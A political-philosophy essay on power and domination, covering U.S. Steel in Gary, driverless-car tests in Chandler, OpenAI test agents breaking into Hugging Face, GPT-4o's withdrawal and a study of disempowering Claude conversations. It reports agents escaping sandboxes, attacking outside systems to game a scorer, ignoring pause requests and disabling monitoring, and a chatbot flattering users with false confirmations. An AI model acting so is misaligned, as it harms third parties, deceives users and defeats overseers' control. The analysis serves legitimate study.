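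Lukes replies that someone may have exercised power even if this is difficult to show. This is correct, but it gives no reason to believe that U.S. Steel did. The facts of the case are a better reply. For the later years, Gary seems to pass Polsby's own test, provided there were enough activists, because they wanted an ordinance and could not get one. For the earlier years, before anyone had raised the matter, Crenson has to rely on the comparison with other cities. That comparison also partly answers Wolfinger's objection. If the theory that people want clean air were wrong, we would not expect East Chicago to have acted in 1949, and there would be no obvious reason for the issue to do worse in cities where industry had a reputation for power.

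The comparison cannot rule out every other explanation. Because so many people in a one-company town work for the company, they may see it as powerful and also care more about the steel industry than about air pollution. Crenson found that cities concerned with business and industrial development tended to ignore their dirty air.

### Powerful or lucky?

Another objection grants that U.S. Steel got what it wanted and denies that this shows power. Brian Barry, whose argument Lukes and Haglund report in order to criticise it, defines luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying. "Decisiveness" is how much that probability rises if you try. The chance of success for someone who tries is therefore the sum of the two:

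chance of success = luck + decisiveness

Suppose that hardly anybody in Gary minds the smoke. The chance that a year passes without an ordinance is 95 in 100 if U.S. Steel stays out and 97 in 100 if it fights, so its luck is 0.95 and its decisiveness 0.02. Its low decisiveness does not make it weak, because it faced almost no opposition. Now suppose that most of the council wants an ordinance and fears nobody. The company escapes one 10 times in 100 if it stays out and 80 times in 100 if it fights, so its luck is 0.10 and its decisiveness 0.70. Barry measures power by the range of such unfavourable situations in which an actor is decisive, so an actor with many friends and no enemies may succeed constantly and still have very little power.

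Keith Dowding adds that luck can be systematic. Because of the way society is organised, some groups regularly get what they want without acting, and he includes capitalists in capitalist countries among them. He warns against assuming that somebody powerful must be stopping people who are powerless, since they may simply find it hard to organise. Crenson's own analysis shows why this is so for clean air. The costs of control fall on a few firms, which have strong reason to resist, while each resident gains so little that few will campaign. But the residents of East Chicago faced the same difficulty, so it cannot by itself explain why Gary took thirteen years longer.

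By Dowding's test, a group is powerful rather than merely lucky if it can respond when somebody challenges its interests. Applying the test to Gary means imagining a challenge that did not happen, such as the council passing a strict ordinance in 1950. U.S. Steel would count as powerful if it could then have made the council repeal the ordinance, weaken it or leave it unenforced, perhaps by announcing that its next furnace would go to another state. If the company had protested and the council had enforced the ordinance anyway, the officials' fear would have had little basis, and the company would have been merely lucky that they were so timid.

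If officials wrote the 1962 ordinance with U.S. Steel's likely reaction in mind, they never found out what would have happened had they ignored it. The Indiana Historical Bureau's *The Politics of Pollution in "The Region"* (2018) quotes Carl Weigand, an air pollution official from a nearby town who was dealing with a Federated Metals smelting plant in 1969. Sometimes, he said, a company only had to call a councilman and mention that "we could move this operation", and pollution rules would go unenforced. Weigand added that he was stubborn and kept at it. This is one official's complaint about a different company's plant, but it suggests that companies in the area could respond when challenged, and that a phone call might be enough.

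Barry's definition of luck also has a difficulty. A company can get what it wants without trying because nobody wants an ordinance, or because people want one but are afraid to propose it. Both cases increase the company's luck as Barry defines it, yet in the second case the company succeeds because of what people think it would do. Dowding half concedes this when he says that capitalists have no need to intervene, partly because they are lucky and partly because politicians may fear that they would.

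Lukes and Haglund reject the idea of systematic luck. They argue that "luck" explains nothing, and that people acquire a reputation for power through earlier shows of power, dealings with other powerful people and access to the media. This fits U.S. Steel, which had built the city. But their rejection goes too far, because some beneficiaries do nothing to bring about their good fortune. A hypothetical small foundry in Gary that also emitted smoke freely until 1962 would have enjoyed the same freedom from regulation as U.S. Steel, year after year, even though no councilman had ever worried about what it might do. The council would have behaved the same way if the foundry had been unable to hurt anybody.

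The same question probably has a different answer for U.S. Steel. If everyone had known that the company could not or would not retaliate, the council would probably have acted earlier, as East Chicago's did. If so, the company's inaction was an exercise of power, while the foundry's was luck. This holds whether or not U.S. Steel wished to run the city or gave it any thought. The executives could have removed the fear at any time by telling the council that they would live with an ordinance. The people of Gary could not make them say so, and the pressure that finally helped to end the silence came largely from the state and federal governments.

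## Outsiders exposed by a developer's tests

In December 2018, some residents of Chandler, Arizona, were furious with Google for testing self-driving taxis on their streets. Google had not injured any of them, whereas the people of Gary breathed U.S. Steel's smoke every day. Still, they slashed the cars' tires, threw rocks at them and waved guns at them. One car had nearly hit the ten-year-old son of a Mr O'Polka, who told an interviewer that he did not want to be "their real-world mistake". His wife complained that nobody had asked the family whether it wanted to join a "beta test", a public trial of an unfinished product.

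In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. Nobody had asked Hugging Face to accept the risk either, and this time the tests caused harm.

### A risk that comes to nothing

In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, the philosophers Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) discuss the Chandler case from the *New York Times* and argue that the O'Polkas were complaining of domination. By imposing a risk on people, they mean making something bad more likely to happen to them. In neighbouring Tempe, an experimental self-driving car hit and killed a woman. The O'Polkas faced what Judith Thomson called a pure risk, one that never turns into harm, but Maheshwari and Nyholm think that exposing them to it still wronged them.

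Other philosophers agree that exposing someone to a risk can wrong them even if no harm results. They usually argue from invented cases. In one, a friend plays Russian roulette on you while you sleep, the gun doesn't go off, and you never find out. In another, a drunk driver speeds towards you.

Aaron James explains the roulette case by your interest in avoiding risks that you cannot control. The friend would respect this interest if he let you decide whether to put the gun to your own head. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept this explanation but think it omits the fact that somebody else had the control over the gun that you lacked.

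Rahul Kumar's contractualist account rests on the terms people can reasonably expect one another to keep. On this account, the drunk driver breaks a legitimate expectation that drivers will keep the danger within acceptable limits. Kumar also remarks that the driver takes your life in his hands, but Maheshwari and Nyholm point out that this remark plays no part in Kumar's explanation. The omission matters in Chandler, where the residents' quarrel was partly about who had set the limits.

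John Oberdiek compares imposing a risk on someone to laying death traps in her way. Even if she never steps on one, she has fewer safe paths to choose from, which reduces her autonomy, and whoever laid the traps acted as if he had authority over her life. This is close to Maheshwari and Nyholm's view, but they object that Oberdiek describes people who wrongly presume to have such authority, whereas Google really did have the power to send its cars past the O'Polkas' house.

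Maria Paola Ferretti focuses more on options than on authority. She holds that a risk wrongs people by reducing their negative freedom, the range of things they can do without external obstacles. The test cars took away the option of walking safely down the street. Maheshwari and Nyholm agree, but think that counting lost options leaves out who took them away. A sheet of ice could remove the same option without giving anyone power over the O'Polkas.

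In their own account, they start from Pettit's conditions for domination and ask whether a company can impose a risk at will and with impunity. They say the companies testing driverless cars moved from states such as California to Arizona because its rules were looser. Arizona did not require certain special safety licences, and no law required anyone to consult the people living along the route. "With impunity" is a little strong, since a family could presumably have sued if a car had hit their child. But a lawsuit would not have given the O'Polkas any say during the trial itself.

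Unlike the other four, this account also considers what the company could do next. The O'Polkas had reason to worry about next month's tests as well as the car that had already missed their son. Maheshwari and Nyholm find the same worry in Ms Carrion, a cleaner who asked, "So who guarantees my safety?" She was sent to work in March 2020 without a warning that she might catch the coronavirus there.

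People who live with such a power may also take on burdens to protect themselves from it. Someone afraid of an attack on the street may take taxis everywhere or stay at home. Maheshwari and Nyholm compare these precautions with a slave's efforts to stay on good terms with his master, and they include the Chandler attacks among the burdensome steps that people feel driven to take. The residents who slashed tires risked prison, though they were not trying to win anyone's favor.

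Maheshwari and Nyholm say that a company can exercise dominating power negligently or recklessly as well as on purpose, and they blame the danger in Chandler on negligence by Waymo, Google's self-driving car business. Pettit, whose theory they borrow, counts an act as interference only if the agent does it knowingly. The two views are compatible if Waymo's negligence was in how it ran its cars, because it knew that it was testing them on public streets.

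### Everybody imposes some risk on everybody

A person who throws a frisbee in a park puts strangers at slight risk without asking them. Drivers do the same to one another. If imposing a risk at one's own discretion is domination, we all seem to dominate one another through ordinary activities like these.

Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that such activities may involve some domination, but that domination is only one reason against them, and the benefits of parks and roads often outweigh it. They think the benefits of driverless taxis do not outweigh the complaint of people who never agreed to the tests. This is their weakest answer, because earlier in the same paper they hold that a risk which creates a relation of domination is likely to be impermissible whatever its benefits. If benefits can excuse driving, Google could reasonably ask why they cannot excuse a trial that may one day save many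 lives.

A better reply can be drawn from Maheshwari and Nyholm's own paper. They treat domination as a matter of degree, which depends partly on how many important choices the power affects and how reliably the people under it are protected. An ordinary driver needs a licence and has to obey traffic laws, and a court can punish him if he doesn't, so his power to endanger others is far from uncontrolled. The sober driver is distinguished by driving under rules that other people can enforce. It would not be enough to say that drivers endanger one another equally, since Maheshwari and Nyholm hold that two drunk drivers can dominate each other.

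This reply implies that a company can dominate people while making them safer. Suppose Google's cars hit people half as often as human drivers do. Replacing human drivers with them would make the O'Polkas safer, but they would still have no say in the trial. If the town had approved the same cars after a public hearing and could withdraw its approval, the company would dominate the residents less, but the chance of a collision would be no lower. The account therefore doesn't measure how dangerous a trial is, and a parent might reasonably care more about the danger.

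It does affect what would count as a remedy. Ferretti suggests compensating people by giving them new options. Maheshwari and Nyholm answer that the company could still decide what risks to impose after compensating them, so they prefer to give people a part in the decision. They leave open how this would work. A veto for every household would end most trials. A majority vote could still leave the O'Polkas with the cars, though they would have had a chance to contest them.

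Another objection is that the risk may only be a symptom of existing domination. Ms Carrion's employers had power over her before the pandemic because she needed the job. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that an employer who already controls a worker's hours can gain power over a new part of her life by also controlling whether she is safe from infection. The objection is weaker in Chandler, where the O'Polkas did not depend on Google for a wage or a home, so the trial itself seems to have created the relation they complained about.

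A last objection is that the account leaves out children and animals, since Pettit meant his theory of freedom for relations between adults. Maheshwari and Nyholm discuss the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who edited the genes of two healthy embryos and so exposed the twins to a risk of cancer. They accept that this may be wrong for some reason other than domination, such as a failure of care. Their answer is sensible but awkward for their main case, in which the car nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, because their theory explains his father's complaint better than the boy's own.

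### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tests how capable its models are at cyberattacks. An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company placed the agents it tested in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep their actions from affecting anything outside. The agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products and were given the task of exploiting weaknesses in software. Some of the problems may have had no known solution.

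The agents got out and attacked several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Each was a separate run of a model, in most cases one that OpenAI had not released.

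METR carried out the investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days at OpenAI's premises. They read the reasoning that the agents had written as they worked. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the report that the agents most often joined the attack to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick or tamper with it. Other agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, or for passwords and computing resources that the group could share. OpenAI emphasises the search for solutions more, but both accounts describe cheating on a test.

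Many of the agents had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating. After reading a paper about the test, they believed the scorer would reject that answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they expected, so breaking into Hugging Face could not have raised their scores.

According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and found that the activity inside its systems lasted roughly two and a half days. It said the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed connected to the test or a similar one, and it reported no effect on customers' other models and datasets. OpenAI says the agents also obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging system and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Axios' *OpenAI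 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) names other affected outsiders, including a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs.

None of the reported motives was a wish to control Hugging Face. The agents wanted something from its computers as a means to another end. They do not all seem to have been indifferent to the company. OpenAI quotes an agent that described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and "risky", then added that it still had to reach its goal. Another wrote that it should not do real harm and paused, but carried on when a different agent posted a go-ahead. Some agents called the attack unethical and refused to take part.

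The refusals suggest that the effect on outsiders influenced some of the agents. Others noticed the problem and continued, so the effect mattered too little to them to change what they did, which is close to indifference but not quite the same. A model's written reasoning is also imperfect evidence, because it may not include everything that produced the model's behaviour.

The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, which makes their account of the agents more credible. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so the main sources on those are the company itself and a state that is now suing it.

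### The agents or OpenAI?

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the break-in as "OpenAI's attack" and "entirely foreseeable". The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", in which AI agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed". Bonta attributes the power to OpenAI, while the company's wording makes the agents sound more like independent actors.

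In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) offers a way to decide between them. He thinks it very likely that A has power over B if A can make a substantial difference to B, could have acted otherwise, and is not under anyone else's effective control. A program that applies fixed rules does not meet these conditions, because it is a tool of the people who installed it, and they hold the power. But a system that has learned its own behaviour, and works too fast and on too large a scale for its makers to control, may exercise power itself. Lazar stresses that this does not make the system conscious or a moral agent.

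The agents had a substantial effect on Hugging Face. Other agents read the same message board and refused, which is some evidence that these agents could have done otherwise.

Lazar's remaining condition is harder to apply. OpenAI did not know what the agents were doing to Hugging Face at the time. OpenAI says a security alert on 19 July led it to the activity, which it connected to Hugging Face the next day, a week after the attack. In the complaint, Bonta says OpenAI claims it learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control. In either account, nobody at OpenAI was steering the agents or able to stop them in time.

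Yet OpenAI had chosen the test and its safeguards. It later found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test when run with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. For these tests, OpenAI had not switched on its existing system for monitoring the models' reasoning, which it also concluded would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Axios reports that another monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation.

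During the attack, the agents met Lazar's conditions, or came close, so they had power over Hugging Face. OpenAI also had a different power, to decide whether Hugging Face and everyone else on the internet would face the risk of such an attack. Similarly, a farmer who leaves his bull behind a weak fence doesn't control the bull once it is in the road, but he did decide where it would graze.

National Law Review's legal commentary *Rogue AI Agents Probed* observes that courts cannot punish software, so responsibility has to fall on the people and companies behind it. This settles who is responsible but does not show that the software had no power. Lukes ties power to responsibility and would resist separating them. Lazar does separate them, which seems right when the software that did the damage cannot be held responsible for it.

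Republican theory also requires an agent who does the dominating. An AI agent that worked around obstacles for days arguably meets Pettit's undemanding definition of an agent. It is more doubtful that all 700 together formed a single agent. Lazar distinguishes a group, which has some internal structure such as rules for making decisions, from an aggregate, which has none. The agents divided up the work, and at one point many of them waited when one asked them to. At other times they got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause.

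### A mugging and a standing power

A mugger who holds you at gunpoint in a park has you entirely in his power for a minute or two. In *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (2020), Dorothea Gädeke distinguishes this episodic power from domination, which on her view has a structural dimension and requires a background of unequal social status. The mugger has wronged you badly, but once he runs off, nothing in the way your society works leaves you subordinate to him.

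Maheshwari and Nyholm use the term more broadly. They think the gunman creates a temporary relation that you cannot leave without risking your life or your money, so a single episode can be enough for domination. They also allow that some episodes are too slight to count as domination and only make a person more vulnerable to it later.

The agents were more like the mugger than the slaveholder because they had no lasting position from which to keep Hugging Face under their power. After the incident, OpenAI locked away the model that had done most of the damage. Gädeke's view implies that the agents did not dominate the company, while Maheshwari and Nyholm's implies that they perhaps did for a few days in July.

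OpenAI's position was more lasting. It can keep running new tests, and it decides how dangerous the model will be and how securely it is contained. Outsiders cannot easily leave this relationship. Hugging Face would have to disconnect from the internet, which would end its business.

Pettit's theory does not fully capture this power. If OpenAI's managers ordered an attack on Hugging Face, they would presumably face prosecution, like the doorkeeper who would go to prison for shutting a door. The law therefore gives Hugging Face some protection against an intentional attack, but it gave much less against a test that might go wrong. Maheshwari and Nyholm's account fits here because it treats the ability to expose people to a risk as a power in its own right. A company can have that power over outsiders even if it would never dare to hurt them on purpose.

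Gädeke holds that domination requires unequal status, and it is hard to see Hugging Face as socially subordinate to OpenAI. It is a well-known company that could investigate the break-in, publicise it and reach OpenAI by telephone. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, even said that he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*). The O'Polkas had none of these advantages against Google, though they were citizens with the same legal rights as its managers. Anyone who thinks that domination needs a subordinate class will find it in neither case. It seems better to say that OpenAI and Google both held a standing power to endanger outsiders, and that Hugging Face was much better placed to respond.

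OpenAI says that it had tested the sandbox and considered it sound, so it may have given some weight to outsiders' safety and misjudged the danger. But it ran these tests without protections that it had given its public products, which suggests that it thought harder about its users than about the people an escaped model might reach.

### Checks that came afterwards

After the break-in, OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly and restricted their access to the internet. It now requires automated monitoring of the models' reasoning whenever it trains or evaluates its more capable models with tools. When one of the most serious alerts goes off, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also temporarily paused some training and began teaching its models to stop, or to ask for help, when a task looks impossible.

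These changes probably make outsiders safer but don't give them any control, because OpenAI chose the measures and could relax them again. Similarly, the blacksmith's owner could promise never to sell him and still have the legal power to do so.

Outside checks came later. In October 2026, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the US Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic about recent incidents and their safeguards. In November, Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it created a public nuisance and misled the public about how carefully it ran its tests. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he blamed an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety. No court has tested these claims.

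If true, two of the allegations show that OpenAI's control over its agents was still weak in the autumn. IBTimes UK reports that on 20 September, after the new safeguards, another agent allegedly escaped during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI reportedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before anyone stepped in. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta also says OpenAI reported in October that some agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

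Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 occasions on which it had lost control of its agents, but had made only 27 of them public. The figure is not a count of successful attacks. The alleged nondisclosure matters because outsiders cannot contest a danger they have never heard of, whereas the O'Polkas could at least see the cars.

California is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for every violation. A court might count differently, but 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit would total $400,000, a small sum for a large AI company. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices. An order to change how OpenAI runs its tests would do more to reduce its power over outsiders, because the company could not drop court-ordered safeguards whenever it liked.

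OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seems to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be a fair complaint, but it also means that outsiders are at risk from more than one developer. Anthropic has disclosed that its own models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. An order against OpenAI alone would leave Hugging Face exposed to other developers' tests.

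## A chatbot withdrawn from the people who relied on it

Unlike the O'Polkas and Hugging Face, who never chose to deal with the companies that endangered them, the people who talked to GPT-4o chose OpenAI. Many paid for a monthly subscription, which they could cancel at any time. GPT-4o had been the default model for most users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, until the company removed it in August 2025. OpenAI brought it back within days and withdrew it again six months later. Some users were annoyed, and others grieved as if someone had died.

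### Removed, restored, retired

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o and several other older models from the consumer version of ChatGPT. Old conversations now opened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that users got no deprecation period, the notice a software company usually gives before ending a product. Developers kept GPT-4o through the API, a paid connection that lets other programs use OpenAI's models, and OpenAI published a policy on retiring models for them. For ordinary users, OpenAI wanted, among other things, to replace a confusing menu by having GPT-5 pick a suitable model for each request.

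Users protested immediately. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life". *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that other customers cancelled their subscriptions. On 8 August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the model would return for Plus subscribers and that the company would watch usage to decide how long to keep it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that by 12 August it was a standard option for everyone who paid, at a minimum of $20 a month. People with free accounts did not get it back. Altman promised "plenty of notice" if the model were ever withdrawn again.

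On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that its newer models now had the warmth and the help with creative work that people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It also said that retiring the model would let it concentrate on the models most people used (OpenAI, 2026). This time OpenAI went ahead, although over 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model and one woman told the BBC of her tears over the "death" of her AI husband, Barry (Small, 2026).

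The announcement did not mention safety. But people briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm and wanted to move users to safer models (reprinted in To Vima as *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*). Critics called GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it agreed with people and flattered them at the expense of the truth. OpenAI had admitted in August 2025 that the model had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Keegan's *OpenAI shuttering 4o model due to sycophancy that was hard to control* reports that by February 2026 a California judge had consolidated thirteen lawsuits alleging harm from ChatGPT.

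The claim that safety motivated the withdrawal comes from unnamed sources, but it fits what OpenAI had said about the model. Safety can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI left GPT-4o in the API, where other companies could still build chatbots on it.

### Was OpenAI indifferent?

According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*, Altman said after the protest that OpenAI had "for sure underestimated" how much people valued some of GPT-4o's features. Taken literally, this means the company had considered the matter and got it wrong, but an executive might also say it if nobody had considered the matter at all.

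OpenAI's actions are better evidence. The indifferent miller would have repaired his wheel on the same day however many gardens lay below the mill, but OpenAI seems to have considered how many people its decisions affected. It restored GPT-4o after many users protested, and it cited the small number of remaining users when it retired the model. In between, it also worked on making its newer models warmer. "Indifference" is therefore too strong a word for the February decision.

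It better fits the way OpenAI carried out the August removal. The company was going to keep running GPT-4o for developers anyway, so it could have given everyone else a few weeks' warning without having to preserve a model it had otherwise finished with. Developers could plan around a published policy, while a novelist halfway through a draft found out when the model disappeared.

The 0.1% figure also poorly reflects what was at stake in February. To Vima notes that it could still mean hundreds of thousands of people, and that those who wanted GPT-4o had to pay and then select it from a submenu for every new chat. If OpenAI counted free users in the total, it included people who could not have chosen the model. A headcount also treats someone who used GPT-4o for birthday rhymes the same as someone who talked to it every night after a bereavement, so a company that decides by daily usage ignores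 how deeply people were affected. Dahl doubted that anyone could combine the depth of an effect with the number of people affected.

If OpenAI did retire the model partly to protect people, it acted like the slaveholder who withholds the blacksmith's wages to keep him from drinking. It may have judged correctly, and it also had lawsuits to consider. But because its announcement didn't mention safety, users had no chance to dispute that reason or propose a less drastic step, such as keeping the model with extra safeguards.

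### What complaining achieved

OpenAI could decide which models ChatGPT offered, who could use them and for how long. *Digital Domination* gives an example with more obvious political importance. When Victor Miller used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor, OpenAI blocked his access to end the campaign. Even if the decision was sensible, a private company made it rather than the voters.

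Users' complaints changed OpenAI's mind in August but not in February. Users had influence in August, but Altman still decided how long the model would stay. They would have had control if they could have made OpenAI keep it, or at least made the company justify the retirement to someone with the authority to block it. OpenAI's power was therefore largely uncontrolled in the republican sense, even when the company used it as users wished.

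The promise of notice did not change this much. Altman never said how many days he meant, so nobody could say whether fifteen counted as "plenty". Business customers have had somewhat better terms. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains that organisations whose work relied on an earlier model could turn on access to some older models for a limited transition period after a later upgrade, though GPT-4o was no longer among them.

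Users seem to have cared about this treatment as well as about the model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorts posts from the Keep4o protest movement by theme and counts 8,548 about people's experiences with GPT-4o. Its figures imply that about 8,790 were about OpenAI's response and whether people trusted the company. The paper puts complaints about notice periods and the pace of retirement in a separate category.

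### Customers can leave

OpenAI's defenders can reply that a customer who can switch products is not dominated. If the blacksmith could leave his owner without penalty and live equally well across the street, the owner would have little power over him. ChatGPT's customers can cancel at any time, and the cancellations in August may have done as much to bring GPT-4o back as users' pleas did.

The strength of this reply depends on what people lose by leaving. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines 1,482 posts from the Keep4o protest. About 13% of the posts showed practical dependence on the model. Users had learned its quirks, refined their prompts and built their work around its answers, and this effort was wasted when the model was withdrawn. About 27% showed an emotional attachment, such as companionship. Some posts showed both, and roughly a third showed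 at least one. These percentages come from people who protested in public, so they don't describe GPT-4o's users as a whole.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests reading the protest as grief over an attachment rather than a rational judgment about lost capabilities. The posts about ruined workflows do not fit that description. The paper also reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If this is true, users may find the model hard to give up partly because of its effect on them, and their protest is less reliable evidence of what is good for them. Lukes would want to know what they would choose once relatively free of that influence. But a company that has profited from their attachment is badly placed to dismiss it as a symptom.

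Because leaving was hard, OpenAI had the most power over subscribers while it still offered GPT-4o. A subscriber who had spent months adapting her work to the model would probably have accepted a higher price or a smaller message allowance to keep it. The retirement hurt her, but it also reduced OpenAI's power over her. She lost GPT-4o whether she stayed or left, so she had less reason to stay.

*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes attempts to recreate the model before the February deadline. Willison had thought a small number of users might move to other chat services that reached GPT-4o through the API. But they would still depend on OpenAI, which promised in its January announcement only that the API would not change "at this time".

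In *Digital Domination*, which also responds to the objection that users can leave, Matthew Hamilton says he thinks social media and targeted advertising companies have power over people whether or not they intend to interfere with them. A man shopping for an engagement ring may use a private browsing window in case advertisements on a shared device give away the surprise. Nobody has stopped him from buying anything, but he has changed his behaviour because of what the advertising system might do.

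Hamilton's first answer is that leaving can mean giving up too much. Google collects data through email and document storage, so escaping advertising based on that data would require disconnecting almost entirely from the internet. This is much less true of ChatGPT, which a person can cancel without losing her email account. His second answer is that people who leave a platform still live under the politicians and laws that its remaining users help to choose. This has little bearing on the withdrawal of GPT-4o, but it matters for chatbots' effects on people's beliefs and relationships. For example, a man whose girlfriend asks a chatbot whether she should leave him cannot protect himself by cancelling his own account.

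Hamilton recognises that companies have given users some control, such as a "Not Interested" button for unwanted posts. OpenAI's settings for tone and warmth similarly let people adjust the model they are given, but don't let them keep the one they had.

### When there is nowhere else to go

The option to leave helps least when a system decides something that people cannot do without. In *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, Maas (2024) argues that citizens depend on AI systems in health care, finance, the courts and public administration for their basic liberties but have no control over how these systems affect them, and that this is domination. If a biased system denies someone medical treatment, that person may be unable to find work as a result. Maas's conditions for domination concern what the system, together with those who build and run it, can do to people and whether those people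 can hold anyone to account. They do not require anyone to have wanted this.

Maas thinks it is necessary but insufficient for such systems to explain their decisions. A dictator could tell his subjects exactly when, how and why he will interfere with them, and they would still be unable to make him serve their interests. She has similar doubts about inviting citizens to help design a system if its developers can ignore them. She says citizens need "participation teeth", meaning laws that let them force developers to take their input into account.

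Her argument applies to GPT-4o only in marginal cases. Access to a particular chatbot is not a basic liberty, and most subscribers who lost it could write, program or plan their holidays with another model. For them, the power to withdraw it resembles a baker's power to stop making a favourite loaf, which is uncontrolled but hardly domination. The case for calling it domination is stronger for someone who had no therapist or close friends and had come to depend on the model to get through the day. OpenAI had not caused that isolation, but it could take away the person's main source of support with two weeks' notice. A binding minimum notice period would be a modest example of Maas's teeth, whereas letting users veto every retirement would be excessive.

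### What people asked of Claude

A company can also affect its users through what a chatbot tells them while it is available. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Who's in Charge?*, using a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic at the time.

Disempowerment, broadly, is a loss of people's ability to influence what happens to them. Sharma and colleagues define it more narrowly, as the extent to which people's beliefs about a situation are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might falsely tell her that the forest is degraded scrubland, press her to rank economic needs above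 nature, or write a public comment for her that misstates her position.

Transcripts seldom reveal what a person really values, so the study mostly measures the potential for such distortion. A small model first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated these from "none" to "severe" for each type of distortion. The researchers used Clio, a tool that groups and summarises conversations so that nobody has to read them individually. Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its own account of the study:

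| Potential distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In severe cases involving beliefs, Claude told people who thought they were under surveillance that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". In cases involving value judgments, it called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic". In cases involving actions, it wrote complete romantic messages, sometimes with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software. Severe cases are rare, but at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 involving severe distortion of beliefs.

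The researchers also found signs that the potential had become real. Users had apparently adopted false beliefs or acted on them in 0.048% of conversations, and had taken actions at odds with their own values in 0.018%. Some people sent messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Anthropic stresses that users usually asked for this guidance and accepted it with little resistance, and describes them as voluntarily giving up their agency while Claude went along. This counts against calling Claude a dominator, since it could not punish users for ignoring its advice and they could leave the conversation. But a person who asks whether her neighbours are spying on her has not asked for a false answer. Lukes's three-dimensional view of power, which includes shaping what people believe and want, fits these conversations better than the example of the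 slaveholder does.

### Influence that nobody aimed at

In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, but it stayed high when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

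Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes how OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals. OpenAI later said that its changes had weakened the main signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". Rewarding answers that people liked was enough to weaken that check, even if nobody at the company wanted more credulous customers.

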